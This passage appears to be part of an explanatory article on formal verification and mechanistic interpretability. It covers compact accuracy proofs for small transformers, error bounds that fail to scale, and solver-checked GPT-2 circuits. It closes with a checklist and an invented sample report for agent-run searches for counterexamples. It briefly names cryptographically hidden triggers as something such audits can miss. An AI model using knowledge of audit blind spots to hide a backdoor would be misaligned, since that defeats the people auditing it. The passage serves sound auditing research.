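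For other networks, the obstacles are the computation required and the size of the network. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) used explanations of small models to prove how accurate those models are. The models were 151 transformers with one layer and one attention head, trained to read four numbers from 0 to 63 and output the largest. In the explanation, the head gives each number about 3.4 times as much weight as a number one smaller, then copies whatever it attends to.

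There are 64⁴, or about 16.8 million, possible inputs, so a computer can check all of them. The explanation allows shorter proofs. Gross and colleagues showed that if one of these models is right on certain simplified sequences with at most three different numbers, it is also right on the longer list of sequences made from them, so the proof has to check far fewer cases. Where the explanation is incomplete, the proof uses the worst-case value, whereas causal scrubbing would use an activation from a random input.

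| Proof | Average accuracy it guarantees | Calculations needed |
|---|---|---|
| Check every input | 99.92% | About 140 trillion |
| Check simplified sequences | 95.3% | About 34 million |
| Rely on more of the explanation | 70.2% | About 2 million |

The guarantee in the middle row is certain, but it allows almost 800,000 wrong answers. Testing the model on 1,000 random inputs and finding no mistakes would support a higher figure, 99.7%, but only with 95% confidence, and it wouldn't test the explanation. A better explanation gives a higher guarantee for the same amount of calculation, so the strength of the guarantee is a measure of how much the researchers have understood. If the explanation is wrong, the guarantee gets weaker but remains true.

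Trying to prove a network's accuracy from an explanation can expose weaknesses in explanations that had survived other tests. *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (Wu, Jaburi and colleagues, 2024) studied small networks that combine two permutations of five objects. Neither of two conflicting explanations published earlier gave a useful guarantee of accuracy. A new explanation that unified them guaranteed at least 95% accuracy for 45% of the networks, and computing the guarantee was three times as fast as checking every input. For the other 55%, the explanation may be incomplete, or the proof may be too pessimistic. A researcher can't tell which from the failed proof, but could from a counterexample.

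Pessimism is the main reason why these proofs don't scale. Gross and colleagues found that small errors in different parts of a model mostly cancel in practice, but a proof that can't explain why has to assume that they all add up. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) shows how this happens across layers. It uses a crosscoder, which is like a sparse autoencoder but describes many layers at once, and bounds the error at layer l by

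errorₗ ≤ Kₗ × errorₗ₋₁ + new errorₗ

where Kₗ is the most that the layer can magnify a difference in its input. If every layer can triple an error, an error in one layer can be 81 times as large four layers later. The aim was to replace proofs written by hand for each model, but for a full language model with 33 million parameters the bounds were too loose to guarantee anything. They were informative only within single layers.

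At the scale of GPT-2, researchers have proved claims by narrowing them or changing the model. *Towards Verifiable Transformers* (Somani, 2026) uses a solver that either proves a claim about a circuit or returns a counterexample, which is ideal for this search. But Somani first removed the model's normalisation layers, replaced some attention heads with short programs and adjusted the result. The proof covers a circuit that chooses between single and double closing quotation marks on 1,280 fixed prompts. Running the prompts would be enough to check them, but the solver also guarantees that small changes of any kind to the circuit's final activations won't alter the answer. For a similar task with brackets, only a circuit with all 144 heads was exact.

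In *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ladner and Althoff (2026) combine search and proof on an unmodified GPT-2. They ask how far a sparse autoencoder's output can differ from the activations it reconstructs when someone replaces words in the input with synonyms. The largest error an attack finds is a lower bound on the worst case. A verifier proves an upper bound, which a failed search alone cannot provide.

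For the autoencoder at layer 6, the verifier could guarantee for only 2 or 3 of the 20 strongest features that they would stay among the strongest. The verifier can't yet handle the whole model, so the method approximates the set of possible activations separately at each layer. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026), which certifies attention mechanisms in small regions around an input, reports that its bounds become looser as models get larger, with a gap of 30 percentage points in one layer of GPT-2.

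The gap between passing on samples and passing everywhere is large in the few cases researchers have measured. In small image-recognition networks, Hadad and colleagues tested circuits that met a tolerance when they replaced the other activations with zeros or averages. Only 33% to 63% of those circuits still met it when the other activations could take any value that the network produces on a region of inputs. The first test was weak, since it used only one or two fixed replacements, but the result is still a reason not to treat a few successful swaps as close to proof.

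### What to report

A reader can't judge a null result from the sentence "the agent found no counterexamples". Whoever publishes one should state:

- **The hypothesis**, word for word, with its scope and tolerance, how many times the researchers revised it, and how many other hypotheses they tested. If 5 of 50 hypotheses survive a searcher with 90% detection power, that is what one would expect if all 50 were false.
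- **The searcher**, including the model and version, its instructions, tools and budget, and whether its developer also made the model under study.
- **What it tried**, with finished and crashed tests counted separately, and any parts of the scope it never reached.
- **Rejected counterexamples**, with the reason for each rejection.
- **Detection power**, with its interval and a separate figure for each kind of planted error, plus the share of true hypotheses that the procedure wrongly rejected.
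- **Overlap**, meaning the planted errors that every searcher missed.
- **A random sample**, if there was one, with its distribution, its size and the resulting limit on the failure rate.
- **What the search couldn't have found**, such as rival explanations that predict the same results or a trigger that someone hid with cryptography.

With invented numbers, a report on an IOI hypothesis could read:

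> The researchers tested version 3 of the hypothesis, after two revisions. The agent completed 41,200 of 50,000 planned runs, and the rest crashed. It reported four counterexamples, but three were outside the hypothesis's scope and one disappeared on a rerun. Before the search, the agent had found 18 of 20 planted errors (95% interval 68% to 99%): all 15 that needed only a new prompt and 3 of the 5 that needed an intervention. A second agent, from another developer, missed the same two. None of 20 true hypotheses failed the checks. The null result therefore multiplies the odds that the hypothesis is true by about 10, or by 3 at the low end of the interval, and by less for errors that only an intervention can reveal. A separate random sample of 1,000 prompts from the same template contained no failures, so the failure rate on such prompts is below 0.3% with 95% confidence. Nobody tested prompts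 with three names.
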